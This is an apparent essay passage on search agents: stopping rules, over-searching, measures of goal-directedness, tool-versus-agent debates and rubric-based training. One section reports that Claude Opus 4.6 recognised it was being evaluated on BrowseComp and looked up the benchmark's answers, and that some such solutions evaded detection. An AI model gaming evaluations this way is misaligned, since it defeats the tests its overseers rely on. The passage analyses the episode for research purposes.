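One can object that an agent with free searches has no reason to stop early. If c is 0, the agent should search again whenever p′ is greater than p. I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that free evidence never lowers the expected value of an ideal reasoner's decision, because the reasoner can always make the choice it would have made without the evidence. So an agent that knows it has eight actions would do well to search seven times and answer on the last.

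This is largely right about the agents that knew the limit. Zhang and colleagues accept that waiting for a known deadline doesn't reduce accuracy when there is no penalty for calls. They also worked out, with hindsight, which simple stopping policy would have been best for each small model. With no penalty, Qwen3-8B should have answered after the seventh result, which was the deadline. With a penalty of 0.05 per call and a reward of 1 for a right answer, it should have answered after the fifth result, or after three useless ones in a row if that came sooner. So anyone who says an agent stopped too late is assuming a penalty for searching.

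The objection does not justify the behavior of agents that searched to the end and never answered, since they earned nothing regardless of what a call cost. Nobody had told them about the limit, however. The objection also implies that agents should stop sooner once calls have a price. The team tested this by stating the limit and the same prices in the prompt. The three small models still gave most of their answers to broken-tool questions on the last action, and their scores, net of call costs, hardly changed.

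Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted more strongly to the stated stakes. It answered nearly every question, and its accuracy across all conditions reached 66.3%, compared with 61.1% under the rule of five on the same 200 questions. Some of the gain may have come from better handling of badly formatted replies, which the researchers had improved in the meantime. The model was no more likely to answer after a longer run of failures, so telling an agent the stakes can evidently help it without making it weigh evidence against them.

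Good's theorem has a further weakness when applied to language models, which are not ideal reasoners and can't always ignore what they have read. The best policy for Llama-3.1-8B was to answer after three useless results in a row, or after five results in total, even when calls were free, because reading more made it do worse.

### When more searching makes answers worse

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, using questions that have no answer. "Who will be the president of the United States in 2075?" is a simple case. No page contains the answer, so p and p′ are both close to zero, and no value of R would make a search worthwhile. The model should say that nobody knows.

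The test set has 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of these ask about the future, and some rest on a false assumption, like "How many eggs do tigers lay?" Others leave out something essential, like "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. Each unanswerable question has an answerable counterpart of similar length and subject, so a model can't tell them apart by those features.

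Nine models answered the questions with and without a search tool. Search raised their average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the rate at which they properly declined to answer the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Another language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders 84% of the time, so small differences between individual models may not mean much. The overall drop in declining is consistent with Joren and colleagues' finding that adding text through one-shot retrieval also made models less willing to decline.

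Xie and colleagues varied the maximum number of search rounds for the reasoning model o4-mini from 0 to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and levelled off at around seven rounds, while proper refusals steadily declined and the cost kept rising. Telling the model to reason harder had a similar effect: accuracy on answerable questions rose from 74.1% to 74.6%, refusals declined slightly, and the cost of each correct response nearly tripled.

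The researchers explain this by saying that documents mostly record what people know and seldom mention that something is unknown. On unanswerable questions, six models declined to answer 89% to 99% of the time when they had retrieved only documents indicating that there was no answer, but 16% to 20% of the time when they had retrieved only documents that seemed to support one. Documents indicating that there was no answer made up just 13% to 22% of the search results for these questions. An agent that treats an empty search as a reason to look harder could therefore search for a long time before finding one.

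Xie and colleagues divided each system's total cost by its number of correct responses, counting a proper refusal as correct. They set the cost at 1 for each token the model writes, 0.25 for each token it reads and 500 for each search, based on what companies typically charge. The measure includes a cost of searching, c, but its R is fixed because all correct responses count equally. A system that spent a lot to get one medical question right would score worse than one that answered a trivia question correctly for less.

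Simple instructions reduced the problem. When the prompt told six models that declining was acceptable, the average rate of proper refusals rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, and the cost per correct response fell by about a quarter. But accuracy on answerable questions also fell, by 1.5 points. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong answer would be, and the person who writes the prompt decides that for every user.

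### Stopping when every step has evidence

Other researchers have built separate controllers that monitor a search and signal when it should stop. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) describes one based on the steps of the question. For the Opera House question, the controller would require a statement that a certain person designed the building and another that this person studied at a certain school. After each search, a small trained model compares the new sentences with each required statement, and searching stops once every statement has a match.

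This avoids the failure of the one-step rule. Finding Utzon's name satisfies one requirement and leaves the other unmet, so the search continues even though the agent is no closer to naming a school.

Roh and Han tested the method with two agents that could each search up to eight times. The smaller one, with 3 billion parameters, used all eight searches on 78% to 88% of questions. The controller reduced this agent's searches by 20% to 45% on three sets of multi-hop questions when the required statements came from notes that people had written for the test questions. Accuracy rose slightly on two sets and fell from 30.6% to 29.7% on the third. Such notes would not exist for a new question, and the savings were smaller when a model produced the statements from the question alone.

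The larger agent, with 7 billion parameters, had the opposite fault of stopping too early. It almost always stopped by itself, and on 51% to 79% of questions it stopped before the controller had found evidence for every step. On 511 such questions from HotpotQA, making it continue raised accuracy from 16.2% to 32.3%, so advice to search less would have lowered its accuracy.

The threshold in *HALT* requires a match for every statement. The researchers chose it to save searches without losing accuracy, having decided beforehand that a loss of up to two percentage points would be acceptable. That margin is a judgment about stakes, which is reasonable for quiz questions but would be much less so for questions about poison. The controller cannot distinguish the two, because its requirements describe the facts needed and not what the user will do with them.

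### Stopping when nothing new turns up

*HALT* requires knowing in advance what an answer would consist of. Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, rely more on whether the search is still finding anything new. Their main signal is novelty, the share of documents in the latest results that have not appeared earlier in the search. If four of the five latest documents appeared earlier, novelty is 0.2.

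They first examined seven research agents, asking each for its current answer at intermediate points. Most had nearly reached their final accuracy after several rounds but kept searching, increasingly retrieving documents they had already seen. In one case, the agent could have answered at round 8 but continued until round 23. GLM-4.7 and Tongyi DeepResearch, however, kept improving gradually.

The controller combines novelty with measures of how much of the question the agent has covered, how different its latest query is from the previous one, and how close that query remains to the question. A language model uses these signals to let the agent continue, make it stop, or have it try a substantially different query. On BrowseComp-Plus, the fixed-collection version of OpenAI's test of hard-to-find facts, the controller reduced searches by an average of 14 per question and raised accuracy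 by an average of about 3 percentage points. Tongyi DeepResearch's accuracy rose from 37.9% to 47.9% while it made 34 searches instead of 78. An agent that had tended to stop too early made more searches with the controller.

The changed queries probably account for much of the gain in accuracy, so these numbers don't measure the value of stopping alone. When the controller ended the search on a BrowseComp-Plus question, the agent found fewer of the relevant documents than it had without the controller in 18% of cases, and more in 35%. Without the novelty signal, the controller stopped GLM-4.7 after about 15 searches, and accuracy fell to 26.9%, below the 32.0% that GLM-4.7 achieved with no controller.

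Soudani and colleagues wrote the controller's instructions by hand and, as they acknowledge, gave the signals the same weights for every query. They wanted to free agents from unproductive loops on research tasks. Low novelty is a sensible sign of such a loop, but new material isn't necessarily worth having. For example, ten unseen pages about other buildings in Sydney would count as highly novel.

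### Thresholds that disappear after training

The method in Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, uses a threshold only while the model is learning. It gives each search a score:

utility = ρ × novelty + (1 − ρ) × effectiveness

Effectiveness measures how much the retrieved text helps with the task, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. If the score stays below a threshold for several searches in a row, the software inserts the instruction "Stop searching". If the agent tries to stop while recent scores are high and the model's confidence in the known right answer is still too low, the software inserts an instruction to search once more. These instructions become rarer during training and eventually end, by which time the model should have learned when to stop without them.

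This method raised average accuracy on seven sets of questions to 47.9%, which is 9.4 percentage points above one version of Search-R1 based on the same 7-billion-parameter model and 4.8 points above the better version, which scored 43.1%. The method also changes how much of each document the model reads, so the gain may not come only from better stopping. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter model, removing only the instructions to stop or continue lowered average accuracy from 41.1% to 38.0%, which gives a rough idea of what better stopping contributes.

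"Utility" has a narrower meaning here than in decision theory. Novelty and effectiveness together are something like an estimate of p′ − p, the improvement from a search, and the formula includes neither R nor c. Xiong and colleagues chose the threshold to get more right answers on questions that all carry the same reward. After training, there is no threshold left to adjust, so a user with a lot at stake can only say so in the request.

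## Does repeated search amount to pursuing a goal?

A search agent that reads Jørn Utzon's name and then looks up his education may be keeping track of the user's question, or it may only tend to search for the name it read most recently. Only in the first case would it have a task goal, an end that stays fixed while its intermediate aims change. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to distinguish such cases, based on different ideas of what a goal is.

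### Goals that predict behaviour

Daniel Dennett, who invented the three robots, proposed a lenient test in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He held, roughly, that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. Search agents do well on this test, since someone who knows nothing about a model's parameters can still predict that it will look up Utzon's education next. Attributing a goal to BM25 doesn't help, because we can already predict its list exactly from the scoring formula. If we assumed that it wanted to help the searcher, we would wrongly expect it to show the poisoned person the page on symptoms first.

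It is hard to tell whether a system pursues a goal, because some goal will fit any behavior. Karnofsky, quoted in Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, wrote that one could fit a utility function (a score for how good each outcome is) to Google Maps's actions, "as to any set of actions". It is more useful to ask how much better a particular goal predicts the behavior than guesswork does, which *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies.

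Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese on its left or its right. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it has a utility of −1. The hypothesis that the mouse is after the cheese predicts that it will choose each direction with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of β times the utility. Here β represents competence. At zero the mouse moves at random, and at very high values it nearly always gets the cheese. The researchers use whichever β fits the mouse best, so a clumsy mouse can still count as pursuing cheese. The score is the average logarithm of the predicted probability of what the mouse does, minus the same quantity for a random guess. For a mouse that goes the right way 80% of the time, it is

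0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes the right way scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

Suppose a search agent has just read Utzon's name and can choose among four queries, only one of which leads to his school. If it picks that query 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.45, out of a possible 1.39. Scores add up over successive decisions, so a long search can supply much more evidence than a single query.

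The result of a test for goals depends heavily on which goal is tested. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation is perfectly directed towards its own actions, so testing whether a language model has the goal of writing the text it writes would be uninformative. If an agent takes instructions, the goal being tested has to include the instruction. Across a thousand questions, a search agent may show a strong tendency to find whatever each user asked for, even though it shows no steady tendency to find facts about architects.

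The score also describes behaviour only in the situations tested. An agent that habitually looks up the most recent name it read would score as well as one that tracks the question, as long as that name was usually the right one. A low score may only mean that the researchers measured the wrong thing.

### Changing what the actions do

A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as a valve, but nobody would say it was trying to. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) uses this example to argue that observing a system's success is not enough to show that it is an agent. The paper defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world in a different way. The rock does not meet this definition because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

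Their mouse stands on ice, with the cheese on the right 90% of the time. The mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the experimenters move the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, going right succeeds with probability 0.30. A mouse that is after cheese will now go left if it has had the chance to learn of the change, while a mouse with a habit of going right will keep going right.

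A thermostat fails this test because, if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, it would still switch the heater on when the room got cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Similarly, the BM25 formula doesn't change with its users' needs, but the engineers who tune it respond to what those users find useful.

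Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different system if actions had different effects, but the finished system generally is not, because its parameters no longer change. Language models complicate this, since they can respond to what they read without any change in their parameters. If the prompt explains that the search tool now accepts only names, a capable model can immediately write different queries. The test then has to apply to the model together with the text it reads, and experiments are needed to find out which changes the model responds to.

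One such test would be to alter the first page in the Opera House example so that it already names Utzon's school or wrongly credits Peter Hall. An agent pursuing the answer should adapt its next step, while one with only the habit would search for whichever name came last.

### Ability and its use

A system can fail because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it isn't good enough to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has. (Tom Everitt is also an author of the two previous papers, so the three measures are not independent proposals.) Their formula is

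goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the model's abilities − random result)

A model that uses its abilities fully scores 1, even if those abilities are poor.

In one information-gathering task, the model has three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of about 10%, and the model is told that repeated readings help. The researchers separately tested how well each model could estimate the height of a single block, then simulated the towers it would build if it measured that well in the main task. If random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 17 cm and the model's real towers average 16.2 cm, its score is 1.2/2, or 0.6.

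The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, particularly when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and may have fallen only slightly short. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and the longer text did not explain the drop. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got three readings above 10 cm, which is taller than any of the blocks. It wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but built a poor tower without taking them.

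Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each one. These models are now old, so their scores may not apply to current ones. The method is still useful for search, because taking another measurement is much like making another query.

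Persistence is the most obvious sign of a goal, but it can be misleading. Everitt and colleagues counted how many measurements each model took in the single-block task, since psychologists assess human motivation in a similar way. But some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same action, and the researchers could not distinguish this from determination by the count alone. Likewise, an agent that makes a hundred searches may be determined or stuck.

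### Intermediate aims, formed and dropped

Forming intermediate aims and dropping them when they stop being useful is better evidence of a task goal than persistence is. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model could see the whole grid and had to reach a goal square by moving one square at a time. In some grids, a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first. Others had a key but no door, so the key was useless. In a third kind, two equally short paths led to the goal, with a useless key on one of them.

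| Grid | Reached the goal (%) | Picked up the key (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Key needed to open a door | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Key but no door | 98.9 | 17.0 |
| Two paths, useless key on one | 71.4 | 67.3 |
| Same two paths, no key | 75.5 | – |

The model always fetched the key when it needed one, and in the grids with a single useless key and no door it usually left the key alone, which suggests it treated the key partly as a means to an end. But useless keys still influenced its moves. In the grids with no door, 75% of the model's wasted moves went towards the key, and when there were two equally short paths, it picked up the useless key about two thirds of the time. The model seems to have something like a habit of collecting keys alongside its pursuit of the goal square, which it still reached in most runs.

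The researchers also trained small programs, called probes, to read the numbers inside the network while it worked. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and some of the moves to come. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map, and rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its performance. The probes give more direct evidence than behaviour alone could that the model keeps track of a goal, although a probe can recover information that the network doesn't use.

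Search agents show the same pattern less clearly. The research program ODR+ adds sub-questions to its queue as it learns more. When Kimi K2.6 looked for a US state's official bird, it checked the clues against several states before arriving at Idaho. On the same question, GLM 5.1 misread a clue, settled on the Indian state of Uttarakhand, and explained away the clues that didn't fit. Results from fully visible grids may also overstate how well the models would search the web, since any searcher sees only a small part of it. Arghal and colleagues chose such grids partly because even the most capable language models did poorly when they could see only part of the grid, often retracing their steps for no reason.

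The amount of effort an agent spends is another sign of whether it is pursuing a goal. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model could use up to 10 million tokens per question on BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of hard-to-find facts. It answered most questions well before the limit, but the extra allowance made a substantial difference on very hard ones. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not benefit from a larger allowance. Opus 4.6 seems to use more tokens on the questions that need them, as one would expect of a system pursuing an answer.

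### Pursuing a goal badly

The main evidence against treating repeated search as pursuit of a goal comes from the stopping experiments. Most of the agents correctly judged that a broken tool's results were useless, but kept using the tool until they ran out of actions. If they were trying to reach an answer, it is hard to see why they didn't give one.

A natural reply is that pursuing a goal badly is still pursuing it. When people stay in a queue that isn't moving, or reread an email hoping to find something they missed, we still think they want something. Dennett's standard and MacDermott and colleagues' measure both allow for this, since a goal can predict an inept agent's behaviour reasonably well.

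The reply would excuse every failure unless we could distinguish pursuing a goal badly from not pursuing it at all. Two of the tests above help. A system that pursues a goal badly should improve when someone supplies the knowledge or skill it lacks, and it should at least tend to respond when its actions stop working. If a system has the necessary abilities but its behaviour doesn't change with the consequences, the goal explains nothing about what it does.

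The results of the stopping experiments are mixed by this standard. The agents had part of the ability, because they recognised useless results, and Claude Haiku 4.5 often answered correctly when the researchers made it answer. But nobody had told the agents about the limit on their actions, and the small models answered much more often once they knew it. That part of the failure looks like pursuing a goal badly. Yet even when the small models were shown the limit and the running count, they didn't become more likely to answer as useless results accumulated. Everitt and colleagues warn that a low score on their measure can also mean a model doesn't see how its abilities fit together, which would be a failure of planning. However, following an explicit rule to stop after five useless results requires no such insight, and most of the models didn't do so reliably.

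The most plausible conclusion is that the same agent can be goal-directed in some decisions and not in others. Its queries are often good ways to find the answer, but its decision to search again may owe more to habit. The definition of a task goal doesn't require every decision to serve that goal, and people wouldn't meet such a requirement either.

### When the test itself became relevant

In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 provided a much more striking example of using different means to reach the same end. Anthropic reported that in two cases on the BrowseComp test, after long, unsuccessful searches, the model stopped researching the question and looked for the test's answers instead. According to The Decoder, the model suspected it was taking a test, identified which one, and obtained the answers.

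Anthropic also counted other unintended solutions, which can arise when a search comes across answers that have leaked onto the web. An improved detector flagged 11 in the Opus 4.6 runs where one copy of the model delegates searches to others. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, Opus 4.6 still got 8 of the 11 right, so it could usually reach the answer in the intended way too. Its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also flagged 11 such solutions in Claude Sonnet 4.6's delegated runs, and 5 of them were still correct afterwards.

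The episode matters here because the model treated a page about an AI test as relevant to a question on an unrelated topic, such as an obscure television series. Neither BM25 nor an encoder trained on question-and-answer pairs would be likely to rank that page highly for the question's words. The page is relevant only to someone who wants the answer that the testers will accept.

On one reading, Opus 4.6 had come to judge relevance by what would help it give the accepted answer, and the subject of the question mattered only as long as researching it seemed a promising way to find that answer. Training like Search-R1's would encourage this, because it rewards a match with the stored answer however the model arrives at it. But Search-R1 is a different system, and the published description of Opus 4.6's training is too general to show whether anything similar caused the episode.

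On the other reading, the model followed its instruction literally. It was told to give the answer to a question, and it found the answer. A person who couldn't solve a crossword clue might look up the solution, and we would call this cheating only if they knew they were supposed to work it out. This reading explains the model's behavior without a separate aim of satisfying the testers.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because the result depends on how the researcher chooses to describe goals and agents. A mouse that runs to some cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and a tennis player may want to win or to win by a certain margin. A goal and a slightly more detailed version of it can predict the same behaviour in every observed case.

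This case doesn't require so strong a conclusion. Experimenters can often separate two descriptions by testing a situation where they predict different behavior. Suppose that the test's stored answer to one question is wrong, and that the model can tell from the clues. A model seeking the accepted answer would give the stored one, while a model seeking the true answer would give its own. Or suppose that the prompt says to use only evidence about the question's subject. A model that follows instructions literally should then not use the test's answers. Neither experiment would settle every finer distinction, but together they would settle the one that matters to a user.

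Until someone runs those experiments, the two readings remain about equally plausible. On both readings the model has a task goal, because it kept the same end while replacing one whole approach with another. Two cases from a test of 1,266 questions can't show how strong or common this tendency is.

### Where is the goal?

If a search agent has a task goal, that goal could be in the prompt, the reward used in training, the harness or the model's weights. One can examine each candidate by imagining that it changes while the others stay the same.

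Changing the prompt has the most obvious effect, since nearly every query will be different if the user asks about the architect of a different building. The prompt therefore supplies the content of the goal, but it can't supply the pursuit, because BM25 only returns a single list when given the same words.

If a company deleted the file of correct answers it had used to train an agent, the agent would search exactly as before. After training, the reward affects the agent only through its weights, which is why Kenton and colleagues regard simple agents as deriving much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. Training can also leave an agent with aims that compete with the prompt. Everitt and colleagues mention that companies may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring a block twenty times. An agent that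 appears not to pursue the user's goal could sometimes be succeeding at one of these other aims.

The weights contain a disposition to try to answer questions. The probes in the grid experiment found traces of a goal's location inside the network, but the network had computed them from the grid in its prompt. Given a different grid, the same weights would produce a different map. So the weights don't explicitly store the goal of reaching a particular square or of finding Utzon's school.

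The harness often keeps the goal fixed. WebGPT had almost no memory from one step to the next, and its harness showed it the question again at each step. In the BrowseComp runs, Opus 4.6's searches were too long for its context window, so it periodically summarised its earlier work and continued from the summary. If a summary left out part of the question, the rest of the search would have a different goal, even though the weights and the user were the same.

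Delegation spreads the goal out further. In Anthropic's delegated runs, the coordinating copy of the model had no search tools and could only start other copies and assign them work. Each of those copies pursued its assigned part. A copy asked to list the buildings that Utzon designed need not be told why somebody wants the list. The user's goal then belongs to the whole system, and a researcher who examined one copy alone could easily conclude that it had a different goal.

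When a search agent answers questions, the user supplies the goal, training gives the agent a tendency to work towards it, and the harness and the accumulated text maintain that goal from one step to the next. None of this requires the system to set a goal for itself.

### Choosing what to look at

Karnofsky had hoped that very capable systems could remain tools, which calculate and report but don't act. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will tend to turn into agents. Part of his argument is economic, since people would rather have a task done than be told how to do it. The part about intelligence bears on search. Even a system that only calculates has to choose which data to use, how much computation to spend and which outside sources to consult. Some choices lead to better answers, so training the system to choose well improves its answers.

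A guessing game shows how large the benefit can be. One player picks a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the other tries to find it by asking whether it is greater than some number they name. A player who must write down every question in advance needs 999 questions to guarantee success. If each question can depend on earlier answers, ten are enough, because each can roughly halve the remaining range. Gwern's essay cites theoretical results of the same form for systems that choose which examples to learn from.

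Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can match a tool by choosing not to act, and it can do better when acting helps. He adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when not to act. This condition matters for search agents because models sometimes do better without searching. Giving models a search tool made them worse at declining questions that have no answer, and a single search lowered accuracy on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions.

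The wider experience with search supports Gwern's argument better than his proof does. Systems that wrote a new query after reading the first results found more of the needed evidence than systems that read the same number of paragraphs from one search, and using rewards to train their choice of queries improved results considerably more. The step from one-shot retrieval to search agents is close to what he predicted. But his essay also refers readers to *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), in which Eric Drexler argues that narrow-purpose tools will still win out economically.

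Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the nonprofit that Karnofsky was criticising, argued in a 2012 reply that reporting a plan helpfully is itself a hard problem. A plan in a complicated domain has too many consequences to list, so a tool has to choose which ones to mention, and to choose well it needs a good model of what the user cares about. Google Maps avoids the problem because its designers know that drivers care mostly about time and distance. Yudkowsky's point applies to any system that condenses a hundred web pages into a short report, whether or not we call it an agent. It shows that the tool needs information about the user's goals, but not that it needs a goal of its own.

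Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues argue for the opposite policy, designing AI systems without agency, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their proposed "Scientist AI" would help people understand the world without pursuing goals in it. People could also use it to research how to build even more capable systems safely, which Bengio and his colleagues consider particularly dangerous to attempt with agents. To reduce the risk that agency emerges anyway, they suggest a training objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world, or restricting the system to counterfactual queries (questions about hypothetical situations).

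This fits well with the causal test. If training doesn't depend on what happens after the system gives an answer, it doesn't favour a system that adapts its answers to their effects. By contrast, training a search agent by reward favours queries for what they bring back. A non-agentic system could still benefit from several searches if a person or a fixed rule chose the queries, as in IRCoT, which always searched with the last sentence. IRCoT's mixed record against a single search suggests that this would sacrifice some performance, since a fixed rule captures less of the benefit of repeated search than a trained choice of queries does.

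### Does the goal come in unnoticed?

Searching repeatedly doesn't by itself give a system a task goal. Blind feedback searches twice without a goal, so if the first search returns photography pages, the second can drift further into photography. FLARE may search many times while writing one answer, but each search is about a word the model is unsure of, which may have nothing to do with the question. Repeated search pursues a goal only when something in the loop compares what the system has found with what the user asked and chooses the next step accordingly. With a classic search engine, a person did this. In a search agent, the model does it, though unreliably, and the evidence that it does so is stronger for its choice of queries than for its decisions to stop.

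Designers intend search agents to pursue users' questions, but they can overlook exactly what goal the agents have. Search-R1 rewards answers that match the stored ones, and no one had to decide whether the model should seek the truth about the question's subject or simply the stored answer. On ordinary questions, both goals lead to the same searches. The searches differ when ordinary means fail and another route to the answer is open, as happened with Opus 4.6, and even then people notice only if they are looking. Anthropic's original checks missed three unintended solutions in its best single-agent run, and the company counted all three as correct until it improved its detector.

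## Who decides what is relevant when the request is open-ended?

A BrowseComp question has one short answer, so anyone who has that answer can check whether a search succeeded. A request like "Write me a report on heat pumps for my house" has no single correct answer. Many pages about heat pumps are accurate and on topic, and the request doesn't specify which of them belong in the report or when the research is complete.

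### Three people, one request

The same sentence could come from a landlord who rents the house out, a heating engineer who plans to install the pump personally, or a homeowner who lives there and knows nothing about heating.

| Who is asking | Most useful sources | The search can stop when |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Rules for rented homes, grants open to landlords | The landlord can tell whether the law requires a change and whether it would pay, given that the tenant gets the lower bills |
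| Engineer | Manufacturers' tables of heat output at different temperatures | Every number needed to choose and size the pump has a source |
| Homeowner | Running costs and noise in similar houses | The homeowner can decide whether to ask installers for quotes |

The engineer needs the manufacturers' tables, but the landlord has almost no use for them. With a list of search results, each person would skip the pages they didn't need. A research agent has to choose before any of them has seen a page. The same problem affects the controllers that decide when to stop searching. *HALT* stops a search once it has evidence for every required statement, and here those statements would differ for each person.

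### Where the missing standard comes from

The agent can ask. OpenAI's Deep Research, for example, often put a few clarifying questions to the user before it began. Whether a question is worth asking depends on the same kind of calculation as whether to search again. Suppose 60% of the people who send this request are homeowners, 30% are landlords and 10% are engineers. A report written for a homeowner is worth 0.9 to a homeowner, 0.3 to a landlord and 0.1 to an engineer. If the agent guesses that it is dealing with a homeowner, the expected value is

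0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64

If asking lets the agent write a report worth 0.9 to whoever sent the request, the question is worthwhile as long as the user's lost time and patience amount to less than 0.26. If 95% of the people sending the request are homeowners, 4% landlords and 1% engineers, guessing is worth about 0.87, and the loss has to be less than about 0.03. So an agent that doesn't ask is not necessarily making a mistake. But the engineer then gets a report worth 0.1 and is in much the same position as the smaller group in Cooper's example, whose document came last.

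When an agent asks the user questions, the user decides what is relevant, but only on the points the agent raises. If the agent asks a landlord about the budget but not about who lives in the house, the landlord may never think to mention the tenant.

Research products from OpenAI and Google show the user an editable plan before the search starts. The model drafts the standard of relevance, and the user corrects it. Users can easily delete a heading they don't want, but they need some knowledge of the subject to notice a missing one. A homeowner choosing a heat pump, for example, won't add insulation to the plan if they've never heard that it affects the choice.

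An agent can also use stored facts about the user, such as details from an earlier conversation about a tenant. The user supplied these facts for another purpose, and they may be out of date or concern a different house. In *Deep Research in the Era of Agentic AI*, Jaradeh and Auer recommend letting researchers edit what an agent remembers and keeping lasting preferences separate from material for a single project. They also want researchers to state what is in and out of scope, so that a review of cancer biology doesn't drift into plant genomics.

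If none of these sets a standard for relevance, the agent defaults to what reports of this kind usually contain. It learns this from training, and increasingly from training designed for reports.

### Grading by a list of criteria

Search-R1's reward, which checks for an exact match with a stored answer, can't be used for a report. Developers use rubrics instead, which are lists of criteria that a good report should meet. Another language model usually does the grading, and the criteria often carry different weights. In the version used by Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, the score is

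score = Σ (weight × grade) / Σ (positive weights)

where each grade is 0, 0.5 or 1. Weights can be negative for things a report should avoid.

Suppose the homeowner's rubric gives a weight of 3 to comparing running costs with those of the current boiler, 2 to explaining whether the house needs insulation first, and 1 to noise. It gives −2 to recommending a particular model without knowing the size of the house. A report that covers costs fully, insulation partly and noise not at all scores (3 + 1 + 0)/6, or 0.67. If the report also recommends a model without knowing the size of the house, the score drops to 0.33.

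A landlord's rubric might give 3 points to the rules for rented homes, 2 to how costs and savings divide between landlord and tenant, and 1 to running costs. The same report scores 1/6, or 0.17, with or without the recommendation. The rubric makes grading more consistent, but whoever writes it has already decided which reader the report is for.

### Criteria that change during training

DR Tulu is an open research agent built by Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, and its university partners. The team started with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and trained it to imitate about 16,000 research sessions produced by GPT-5. They then trained it with rewards on about 9,000 open-ended requests. Roughly 5,000 of these came from two collections of real users' questions.

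For most requests, the software searched the web with the user's question and gave the results to GPT-4.1, which wrote an initial set of criteria that stayed in use throughout training. About 4,000 requests came with criteria already written. During training, the agent made several attempts at each request. GPT-4.1 read these attempts together, along with the pages the agent had found, and proposed more criteria. Some rewarded useful material that the agent had found but the existing criteria did not cover. Others penalised bad habits, such as copying passages word for word to make the citations look accurate. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, graded the reports.

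To keep the list short, the software retained the added criteria that best separated good attempts from bad ones. Suppose two of four attempts mention noise. The grades for that criterion are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If three mention grants, the standard deviation is 0.43. If all four mention running costs, it is 0, and the software removes that criterion even if running costs are what the homeowner cares about most. Removing it doesn't harm the training, which makes above-average attempts more likely, because a criterion that every attempt meets can't change which ones are above average. But because criteria are removed this way, the final list is useful for training this particular model and doesn't describe what the user needs.

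Shao and colleagues tested the result on four sets of open-ended questions about science, health and general subjects, using rubrics that people had written or checked.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Search-R1 (7 billion parameters) | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-8B with simple retrieval | 36.5 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 50.0 |
| DR Tulu, after imitation only | 53.9 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 64.9 |
| DR Tulu, after training with rubrics | 65.6 |
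| GPT-5 with search | 65.8 |

The comparison with commercial systems is rough, since several of their scores come from samples of 100 questions or from other researchers' tests. Scores on one of the four sets also depend on citations, which the other open agents didn't provide. Search-R1 did worse than simple retrieval with a newer model on all four sets, so what it had learned from questions with short answers did not carry over well to reports.

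Training on one kind of report did not carry over well to other kinds. In a shorter experiment, the team trained only on scientific questions, using fixed grading criteria based on a search. The score on the scientific literature set rose from 73.4 to 82.8, while scores on the other three sets hardly changed or fell slightly. Training with criteria written without a search led to scores about one point lower on average, and using a single general instruction to grade every report gave almost no improvement overall. In longer runs, letting the criteria change raised scores by up to two points.

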